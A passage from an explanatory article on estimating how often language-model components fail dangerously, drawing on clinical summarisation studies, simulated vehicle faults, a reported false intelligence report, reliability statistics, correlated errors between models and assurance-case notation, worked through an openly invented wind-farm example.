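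Two doctors read each note sentence by sentence and labelled a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They labelled a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled the doctors' disagreements.

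| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note (calculated) | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of hallucinations are major. This is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that the average note had over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A team that counted only hallucinations would have missed 77% of the major errors.

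Two of the experiments show that a hallucination count can miss a large difference in major omissions. In both, the model filled in a structured form. The first version produced 4 hallucinations and 61 major omissions in its 25 notes. After several changes to the prompt, the last version produced 3 hallucinations and no major omissions.

The overall hallucination rate of 1.47% averages good and bad set-ups. Of the 191 hallucinations, 54 came from one experiment in which the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, an approach the team abandoned. The team's two best prompts produced 1 and 2 major hallucinations in 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues compare these prompts favourably with earlier research that found 1 error and 4 omissions in the average human-written note. The advantage is smaller if minor omissions count too, since one of the prompts still left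 out 3.4 relevant sentences per note.

There are other reasons for caution. The study tested only GPT-4, which is now old. The researchers compared prompts on the same consultations, so the best prompts may have done well partly because they suited those 25 patients. The preprint, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2024), lists all six authors as working at Tortus AI, a London company, and the first prompts came from the team's own product.

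In a further step, the team graded the major errors by the harm they could cause, using a scale inspired by the certification of medical devices. The scale combines the injury with the number of patients affected. In slightly shortened form, and without its entries for psychological harm, it looks like this:

| Class | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | – | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity |
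| Major | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with recovery expected soon |
| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected soon | Minor injury with slow recovery |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery | Minor injury with quick recovery, or inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, or inconvenience | – |

"Major" has a different meaning here than in the first step. A major error is one that could change a patient's care, even if its worst consequence would be a minor injury.

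A clinical risk matrix combines a consequence class like these with a likelihood, so a rare error that could kill may get the same rating as a frequent one that could cause a small injury. The number of people affected matters for language models because they can repeat an error. If the wind farm's assistant omits an isolation step once, one technician could die, which is a major consequence on this scale. Several people could die before anyone notices if it omits the step every time someone asks.

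According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues found that only one of 30 such studies had analysed the risk to patients. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, in which several cooperating models recommend treatment for strokes, does grade harm separately from hallucination. The hallucination rate fell from 33.6% with a single model to 20.6% with the group, and the average clinical safety score rose from 3.70 to 4.01. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the hallucination rates might expect a larger gain in safety.

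### Injecting hallucinations into a simulated car

The doctors' grades are opinions about what an error could lead to, but in a simulator, researchers can create errors and count the crashes. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* with a self-driving car that has to cross a street while five other vehicles, which have right of way, approach from the left. They ran the simulation 18,356 times, and in 9,661 of those runs they injected false information between the car's perception and its control software.

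The researchers call false information about other vehicles a hallucination, by analogy with language models, but their experiment contained no language model. They altered the simulator's own data about those vehicles, so their results concern perception faults in general. The six types of fault included missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions and delays.

| Injection probability | Odds of an accident, relative to no injection |
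|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 (not significant) |
| 5% | 1.00 (not significant) |
| 10% | 2.36 |
| 25% | 3.47 |
| 50% | 8.53 |

Without injection, a little over 1% of runs ended in an accident. Odds 8.53 times as high correspond to roughly one run in ten.

These results don't establish 5% as a safe limit. In about half of the injected runs, the software determined once, at the start, whether the fault would be present for the whole run. At a probability of 1%, only about ten of some 1,000 such runs contained any fault, which is too few to reveal much. In the other half, the software determined this afresh in each processing cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds. At 1%, the car typically received one false cycle every 1.5 seconds and then correct information again, whereas a wrong torque value on a technician's tablet would not be corrected in the next cycle.

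Lasting errors led to more crashes than intermittent ones, even though about the same share of the car's information was wrong in both settings. Permanent faults, where the information had a 10% chance of being false for a whole run, multiplied the odds of an accident by 3.86. Intermittent faults, where it had a 10% chance of being false in each cycle, multiplied the odds by 2.34.

The odds also depended on the type of error. Missing a vehicle multiplied them by 5.20, compared with 2.23 for detecting one that wasn't there. When either error involved the first approaching vehicle, the odds were 6.09 times the baseline, but when it involved the third, they were 0.24 times the baseline. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues attribute several of these differences to the layout of the junction and the timing of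 the traffic. They tested one junction with a simplified controller, which does not justify applying the ratios to another car or road.

They also report that the gap between the car and the nearest vehicle shrank at every injection probability, and they interpret this as a loss of safety margin that a count of crashes would miss. But the faults alone can't explain the reduction. In the runs with the permanent setting, the average gap was 1.73 metres smaller than without injection, yet only about 18% of those runs, across the five probabilities, contained a fault. To produce the whole difference, each fault would have had to shrink the gap by about 9.5 metres, when the average gap without injection was only 8.62 metres. Something else must have differed between the runs with and without the injection software. The accident results are more convincing because the odds rise with the injection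 probability, and all of those runs used the same software.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

No simulator includes the people who read an output, believe it and pass it on. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes such a case. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

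*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays the events as CNN's sources described them. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation.

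CNN relied on four unnamed people, two of whom described the preparations to board. One said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately reply to a request for comment. The details of the chatbot's error are unknown, so it may have invented the cargo or misread a real document.

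If the account is right, the chatbot only advised an analyst, which would put it in the decision-assistance row of Feakins and colleagues' table. It controlled no ship or aircraft, but one wrong answer still started an armed operation.

A faithfulness test compares an output with its source. In the second use of AI, which formatted the report, the source was the analyst's finding. If the model reproduced that finding accurately, it would have passed the test while making a false claim look more trustworthy. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A team that tests each step separately can miss this, so at least some tests should compare the final document with the original evidence.

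Schuler also reports that US military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. In this case, people caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. This one success is not enough to estimate how often people catch such errors, because a false report that nobody questions is unlikely to reach the news.

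### How well people catch fluent errors

Many designs for language-model components rely on a person to check the output. Doctors sign the notes, drivers take the wheel and technicians are supposed to consult the manual, but there is little evidence that these checks work.

For vehicles, Nascimento and colleagues cite research showing that people who must take over when automation fails often lose vigilance and respond late. In Asgari and colleagues' study, two doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence with the full transcript in front of them, and finding errors was their only task. A doctor who opens a note months later has none of these advantages. About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Asgari and colleagues warn that readers without the full context may struggle to tell which version is true.

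Links to source documents can make summaries easier to check. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for patients with heart failure that link key details to the original documents. In a pilot study, doctors who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster, with no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but accuracy on the whole review doesn't measure the share of false statements that doctors notice. If the summaries contained few errors, the doctors could have done well without catching any.

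The wind farm's engineers need to know how often a technician acts on a wrong answer without checking it, and none of these studies provides that figure. They could measure it on a training turbine, with the energy sources disconnected, by planting wrong answers among correct ones and recording whether technicians open the manual before picking up a tool.

Such a trial is hard to make realistic because dangerous answers are rare. About one in 220 of the answers that pass the detector is dangerous (40 of 8,860), and a technician who has seen hundreds of good answers has little reason to doubt the next one. If half the answers in the trial were wrong, the technicians would soon become suspicious and check everything, and the measured catch rate would be too high. But a trial with 50 planted errors at the real ratio would need about 11,000 answers. The engineers will probably have to use a higher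 proportion of errors than occurs in service and treat the measured catch rate as an upper estimate.

They also have to decide what counts as checking. Rereading "tighten to 540 newton-metres" will not reveal that the figure should be 450, and following a link to the manual will not reveal it either if the link leads to the same withdrawn revision that the assistant used.

### When people and detectors miss the same errors

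Suppose the trial finds that technicians act on 30% of dangerous answers without checking. Applied to the 40 answers that the detector misses each year, this gives

40 × 30% = 12 dangerous actions a year

The calculation assumes that technicians are as good at spotting these 40 answers as they are at spotting the 160 that the detector flags. That may be far too optimistic. The detector tends to miss answers that are consistent and plausible, and these are probably the hardest for a person to doubt. If technicians act on 90% of them, the result is

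40 × 90% = 36 dangerous actions a year

The trial might not show the difference. If the engineers draw its wrong answers at random from all 200 dangerous ones, both of these patterns give the same 30%:

| Dangerous answers that technicians would act on | Of the 160 flagged | Of the 40 missed | Of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians and detector miss errors independently | 48 (30%) | 12 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
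| Technicians and detector miss the same errors | 24 (15%) | 36 (90%) | 60 (30%) |

The software withholds the 160 flagged answers, so only the answers in the middle column affect anyone. If one dangerous action in 50 injures someone, the first pattern leads to an injury about every four years and the second to one about every 17 months. The engineers should therefore run the trial with wrong answers that the detector missed.

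They can also add safeguards that work even if nobody doubts the answer. A technician who always tests that a circuit is dead before touching it will discover a missed electrical isolation step, however convincing the procedure looked. The same test won't detect pressure in a hydraulic line, which requires a gauge and a separate rule for checking it.

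## Estimating how often the component fails dangerously

The estimates of one injury every four years and one every 17 months both assume that 2% of the assistant's answers are dangerous. That rate came from four of 200 test answers, and another 200 questions might easily have produced two or seven. A safety decision therefore needs an upper limit on the rate as well as a best guess. The wind farm's figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any component.

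### A sum over kinds of demand

The probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a randomly drawn demand ends in a dangerous failure. It is found by multiplying each kind of question's true probability of dangerous failure by its share of real use, then adding the results. The overall rate in the test of 600 questions is the same sum, with test results in place of the true probabilities. The shares of real use make up the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* gives this sum for conventional software, where a fixed program either fails on an input or does not, so the probability of failure on each input is 0 or 1. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so its probability of failure on an input can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

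The estimated PFD is 2% with the wind farm's present mix of questions, in which 25% are about torques and limits and 5% are about isolation. If those two shares were swapped, the same assistant would have a PFD of 2.8%, because it fails more often on isolation questions.

Real models can be far more sensitive to the mix of questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of yes-or-no reading questions but only 55.2% of high-school comprehension questions. It therefore fails on 13% of all questions if 10% of them are comprehension questions, and on 41% if 90% are. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change in the mix raises the failure rate only from 11% to 15%.

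Technicians can also word each kind of demand in many ways. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an experiment in which the accuracy of Llama 2 13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A test that covers every bolt but uses only one wording can therefore miss most of the risk. Questions drawn at random from the log already reflect how often technicians use each wording, so engineers who sample this way should not add a separate allowance for wording.

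The number of different errors testers find is a poor substitute for the PFD. The same paper cites a 1984 study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, the wind farm's engineers could fix a hundred unusual errors that a specialist provoked and barely change the rate of errors that technicians encounter.

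### From test results to an upper limit

Suppose the assistant's true PFD is p. The chance that n independent answers contain no dangerous failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the upper limit after a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. If the true PFD were above this limit, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance. With 200 clean answers, the limit is 1.5%. "95% confidence" describes the method, which gives too low a limit in at most 5% of tests. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this assistant's PFD is below 1.5%.

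When a test finds x failures, the exact binomial limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05, summing from k = 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. For four failures in 200, the solution is about 4.5%. The best estimate is 200 dangerous answers a year, but the test cannot rule out 450.

Published limits may be based on a slightly different rule. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided version, which splits the 5% equally between the lower and upper limits. For the wind farm, this version gives a range of 0.55% to 5.0%. After a test with no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/n.

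A kind of question with no observed failures can still add a lot of uncertainty. In the test with 200 questions of each kind, none of the answers about forms was dangerous, so the upper limit on their dangerous failure rate is 1.5%. Because forms and diagrams make up 70% of use, they could add about one percentage point to the PFD, which is half the size of the whole estimate.

The upper limit matters more than the estimate when a team decides whether to accept a component. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* illustrates this with a hypothetical customer-support assistant that a company will accept only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures is below 2.5%. The estimate is 1.8%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant on this evidence. The true rate could still be below 2.5%, and a larger test might settle the question.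 If the wind farm applied the same rule and the dangerous share of its test answers stayed at 2%, it would need more than 2,500 answers to bring the upper limit below 2.5%.

A clean record on a small test can be weak evidence that a model is reliable. For example, *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji et al., 2025) tested eleven models on life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Some questions asked for citations, and experienced practitioners marked any citations of documents that do not exist. Some models invented up to 40% of their citations, but the practitioners found no invented citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models.

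Donaldson and colleagues sensibly claim only that these four models invent fewer than roughly 10% of their citations, because detecting a rate of H takes at least about 1/H data points. Even this claim needs more data than their rule suggests. A model that invents 10% of its citations has a 35% chance of producing ten real ones in a row, so ten real citations support an upper limit of only 26% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 10% takes 29 real citations in a row. Most responses also contained several citations, which are unlikely to be independent.

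### How many trials an integrity level would take

The table lists the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the PFD is below a given limit. The last column compares the limits with the IEC 61508 bands for safety functions that rarely have to act. SIL 1, the least strict level, covers PFDs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

| PFD below | Failure-free trials | The wind farm's traffic | Low-demand band just below the limit |
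|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 11 days | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3.6 months | SIL 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 years | SIL 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 30 years | None (beyond SIL 4) |

These low-demand bands apply only to functions that have to act at most once a year, as an emergency shut-down valve might. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a year is outside their scope, so a supplier would be wrong to call it "SIL 1" on the basis of a 2% PFD, even if it were a complete safety function.

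For functions that have to act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The wind farm's assistant gives a dangerous answer about every 44 hours. To meet the SIL 1 limit, it could give at most one dangerous answer in about 114,000 questions, less than 1/2,000 of its present rate. Showing this by testing would take about 340,000 answers with no dangerous ones, or 34 years of traffic.

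Even showing that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 10,000 is hard. The software could answer 30,000 questions quickly, but the engineers need questions from real use, and the technicians ask only 10,000 a year, so collecting enough takes three years. Asking each question three times would not help, because the runs share the same question. If an expert takes two minutes to check each answer, checking all 30,000 takes 1,000 hours. The supplier will probably replace the model within those three years, and the engineers must then restart the count unless they can justify carrying the old evidence over.

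An assistant also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true PFD is 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The engineers could plan a test that allows one failure, but it would need about 47,000 trials.

The engineers also can't simply fix each failure and start again until they get a clean run. Suppose they test ten successive versions, each with a PFD exactly at the limit. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten passes. They should decide on the number of attempts before they start and set a stricter limit for each.

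### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Long before language models, Butler and Finelli at NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the usual statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software. For example, civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

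Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the trend in past failures as developers find and fix faults. They concluded that these models would still require excessive testing. A component's steady improvement from one failure in 100 demands to one in 1,000 gives little direct evidence about whether it will ever reach one in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They observed that society's requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that rigorous demonstrations are usually missing for the most critical uses. A short calculation shows how little a clean record promises. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally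 likely. After n failure-free demands, the probability that the next n will also be failure-free is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is about one half. After 10,000 questions without a dangerous answer, the assessor has roughly even odds of another year like it. If the turbines will run for 20 more years, the odds of no dangerous answer at all are about 1 in 21.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that assessors can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

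Although these arguments show that a test can certify only so low a failure rate, a test can still expose a bad component. A few hundred questions are enough to show that the wind farm's assistant gives dangerous answers far more often than once in 10,000.

### Adding what the engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it, and Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results. The assessor first describes the plausible failure probabilities with a distribution called the prior. A common choice is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, which acts roughly like α earlier failures and β earlier successes. After x failures in n trials, the average failure probability is

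(α + x) / (α + β + n)

Suppose the assistant gives 200 answers without a dangerous failure. With α = β = 1, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the average is 1/202, or 0.5%. If the engineers believe that similar assistants fail about once in 1,000 answers and set α = 1 and β = 999, the average is 1/1,200, or 0.08%. Both calculations use the same 200 answers, so the lower figure comes mostly from the engineers' belief.

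Even strong confidence in a low PFD may support only a weak claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who states a claim about dependability and a degree of confidence in it. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the PFD is at most 1 in 100,000 and says nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the component always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's doubt, so reducing the claimed PFD further would hardly help.

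Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed HIP-LLM, a method that uses prior knowledge without committing to a single prior. It has three levels. For the wind farm, the lowest level might contain "torques" and "wind limits", the middle level might group these as "technical values", and the top level would be the whole assistant.

Within each group, the success probability θ of every kind of question comes from a shared distribution:

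θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

Here μ is the success rate that the assessor expects for the group, and ν is the strength of that expectation, measured in equivalent observations. Because the kinds in a group share μ and ν, test results for one kind also affect the estimates for the others. This pooling most affects the estimates for kinds with few test questions. The method then weights the success probabilities by the operational profile, as in the sum for the PFD.

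The assessor seldom knows μ and ν, so they have distributions too, a Beta distribution with parameters a and b for μ and a Gamma distribution with parameters c and d for ν. The method is "imprecise" because the assessor gives a range for each of these four parameters instead of a single number. The software repeats the calculation for many combinations within the ranges and reports the envelope from the lowest result to the highest.

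It is easy to make a mistake when turning a belief into ranges for a and b. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an assessor who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, and express this as a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4. The average of μ is a/(a + b), so a = 8 with b = 2 gives 0.8, and a = 18 with b = 2 gives 0.9. But the ranges also allow a = 8 with b = 4, which gives 0.67.

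The method makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each task is an independent draw from a known operational profile, run in a fresh session with no memory of earlier tasks. It also assumes that every outcome is scored as success or failure, and that groups provide no information about each other. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data for their experiments, so they used the sizes of the benchmark datasets as a stand-in for the profile.

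They also simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6%, using the dataset sizes in place of its true profile. With a few hundred trials for most kinds of task, a plain Bayesian calculation without a hierarchy gave 57.3%, and HIP-LLM's central estimates ran from 57.1% to 57.5%. Both were about one percentage point too low, so HIP-LLM was no more accurate here. Its range also missed the true value, because a range of priors does not correct a wrong profile. HIP-LLM does, however, show how much the answer depends on the assessor's beliefs.

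The choice of groups needs particular care in a safety case. If the wind farm put isolation questions in the same group as questions about forms, hundreds of harmless answers about forms could make the isolation answers look safer than their own test results suggest. The engineers should group questions that are likely to fail for similar reasons and also publish the raw counts for each kind of question.

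### Proving a minimum for a single question

All these methods sample answers and count failures, so they reveal little about failures too rare to appear in the sample. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's token probabilities instead. For a fixed prompt, all possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the model assigns that token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to an answer gives the exact probability of that answer.

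The whole tree is too large to explore because the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the answer. But the probabilities of the harmful answers that a search finds add up to a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of harm, provided that the classifier labels those answers correctly. This limit holds whatever shortcuts the search uses. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal states for harmful and harmless answers, then explore the branches that look most like the harmful ones.

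The method was tested on harmful content, not on hallucination. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and answers were checked for harm against a list of chemicals. Ordinary sampling and the tree search each had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a 95% interval of zero to about 5% for the probability of one. The tree search gave a proven lower bound of 6 in 10 million under the most revealing settings. The true probability could therefore be almost anywhere between that bound and about 5%.

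A lower limit can show that a component is too dangerous but not that it is safe. For short answers, adding up probabilities in the same way could also give an upper limit, although Nazeri and colleagues do not calculate one. Suppose the search for one torque question finds complete answers that are correct with a total probability of 90% and wrong with a probability of 6%. The unexplored branches account for the other 4%, so the probability of a wrong answer is between 6% and 10%.

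The method needs access to the model's token probabilities and internal states, which a company that rents a model often lacks. It also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, no later text can make it harmless. This assumption is reasonable for dangerous recipes, but an assistant may write "540" and then correct itself to 450. Each limit applies to only one wording of one question, so the engineers would still have to weight the results by the operational profile.

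### Why a second model helps less than expected

An assistant that gives dangerous answers to 2% of questions could be paired with a second model that answers the same questions, with the software releasing an answer only when both agree. If the second model had the same failure rate and the two failed independently, both would fail on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of questions, or four a year instead of 200. Multiplying failure rates in this way would give a PFD too low to demonstrate directly by testing.

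Butler and Finelli had already warned against it. They found the assumption that separately written programs fail independently to be problematic, and argued that experiments cannot justify it at ultra-high levels of reliability. For language models, researchers have now measured how far the assumption is from the truth. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂:

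P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ is zero when the failures are independent. If two models have failure rates of 10% and 5%, both fail on 0.5% of cases when their failures are independent, and on at most 5%, when the worse model fails on every case the better one does. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims and measured a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. The table applies this value to pairs of models with equal failure rates.

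| Failure rate of each model | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if ρ = 0.25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.25% | 3 |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.53% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.025% | 250 |

At the wind farm, the two models would both fail on about 53 questions a year, instead of the four expected if their failures were independent. The rarer the failures, the larger the factor by which correlation increases joint failures. The 0.25 correlation comes from tests in which errors were common, so it may be too high or too low for rare failures, but an engineer has no grounds for assuming the correlation is zero.

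Comparing two models' answers can expose an error even when both give a wrong torque, because the wrong values may differ. But the comparison catches fewer errors than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results and found that nearly all pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Accurate models had the most strongly correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

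Buying the second model from another company does not reliably reduce the share of false claims that both models accept. In one set of comparisons, Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal states and found that choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the states it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more, so an engineer should give the second model's accuracy priority over whether it comes from a different family.

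Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The engineers write pairs of opposite claims, such as "the torque is above 500" and "the torque is 500 or below", and put each claim to both models separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check showed without any labels that at least 11% were. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because the same pattern of answers appears when both models are right.

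### Votes among three or more models

Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

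k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

By this measure, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the 51 may be matters of opinion, but an engineer should still not treat a unanimous vote as proof.

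The correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict how often all the models fail together. With three models and four questions, for example, a different pair might fail on each of the first three questions, and no model on the fourth. Alternatively, a different model might fail alone on each of the first three questions, and all three models on the fourth. In both cases, every model fails on half the questions, and every pair fails together on a quarter of them. But all three fail together on none of the questions in the first case and on a quarter of them in the second.

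In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With just 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and an error in the reference answers would also make every model look wrong. Still, voting cannot produce a right answer when every model is wrong, so the share of questions on which all models fail limits how accurate voting can be. The engineers should count these questions directly rather than infer their number from pairwise correlations.

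A vote also depends on the software that combines the answers. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend HIP-LLM to systems of several models and include this software as a part that can fail:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two of the three models fail)

Here v is the probability that the combining software fails. However many models the engineers add, the system's failure probability cannot fall below v.

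Tunctürk and colleagues tested the approach on a program that reads a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and extracts its official hazard statements. Three models read the pages for nine substances ten times each, and the software kept every statement that a majority reported.

| System | Failures on substances with several hazard statements | Estimated overall failure probability |
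|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from its actual results | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote gave good protection against the weakest model but was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. If the combining software failed on 5% of demands, the calculated range for the vote would rise to 8.3% to 10.8%, which is little better than Gemini. The real vote failed only once, after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The software then required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. A test with all three models always available would not have revealed this failure.

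The ranges in the table are not 95% limits because, as Tunctürk and colleagues explain, they reflect uncertainty about the prior but not from sampling. The calculation also treats repeated runs on the same substance as independent. When the researchers counted each substance once, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–34% and the calculated range for the vote to 5–41%, so nine substances are too few to show whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is better.

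The formula for shared failures can also represent a cause that makes all three models fail at once, but not one that makes only the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, fail, which is enough for the vote to fail. If Gemini's failures had all fallen on runs where Qwen also failed, the vote would have failed on about 10% of the substances with several hazard statements, compared with about 4% if the models failed independently. In the experiment, the two never failed on the same run, but this could easily have been luck, because their failures came from only four substances.

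At the wind farm, the most likely shared cause of error is an outdated page from the search, which could lead all three models to vote for the same wrong answer. The engineers can test for this by running the whole system, including the search, on questions whose answers changed in the latest revision of the manual.

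## Using the measurements in an assurance case

In the invented wind farm example, the engineers can now estimate how often the assistant gives dangerous answers, how many of these the detector stops and how many the technicians would act on. They still have to decide whether to switch the assistant on. An assurance case sets out their reasoning so that an assessor can challenge specific points.

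### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from a University of York project in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main elements.

| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "The tablet displays the right torque" |
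| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower goals support a higher one | "Argue over each hazard" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | "Results of the March test" |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Where the claim applies | "The turbines in service in 2026" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves unproved | "Technicians have passed the isolation course" |
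| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | "The operator's safety policy sets this limit" |

Arrows lead from the top goal through narrower goals to the evidence. They cannot form a loop, so no goal can support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has left it undeveloped.

The Working Group points out that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The 2021 version therefore adds symbols for recording doubts. A reviewer can attach a challenge to any element, or to the arrow between two elements, and put a cross through whatever the challenge defeats.

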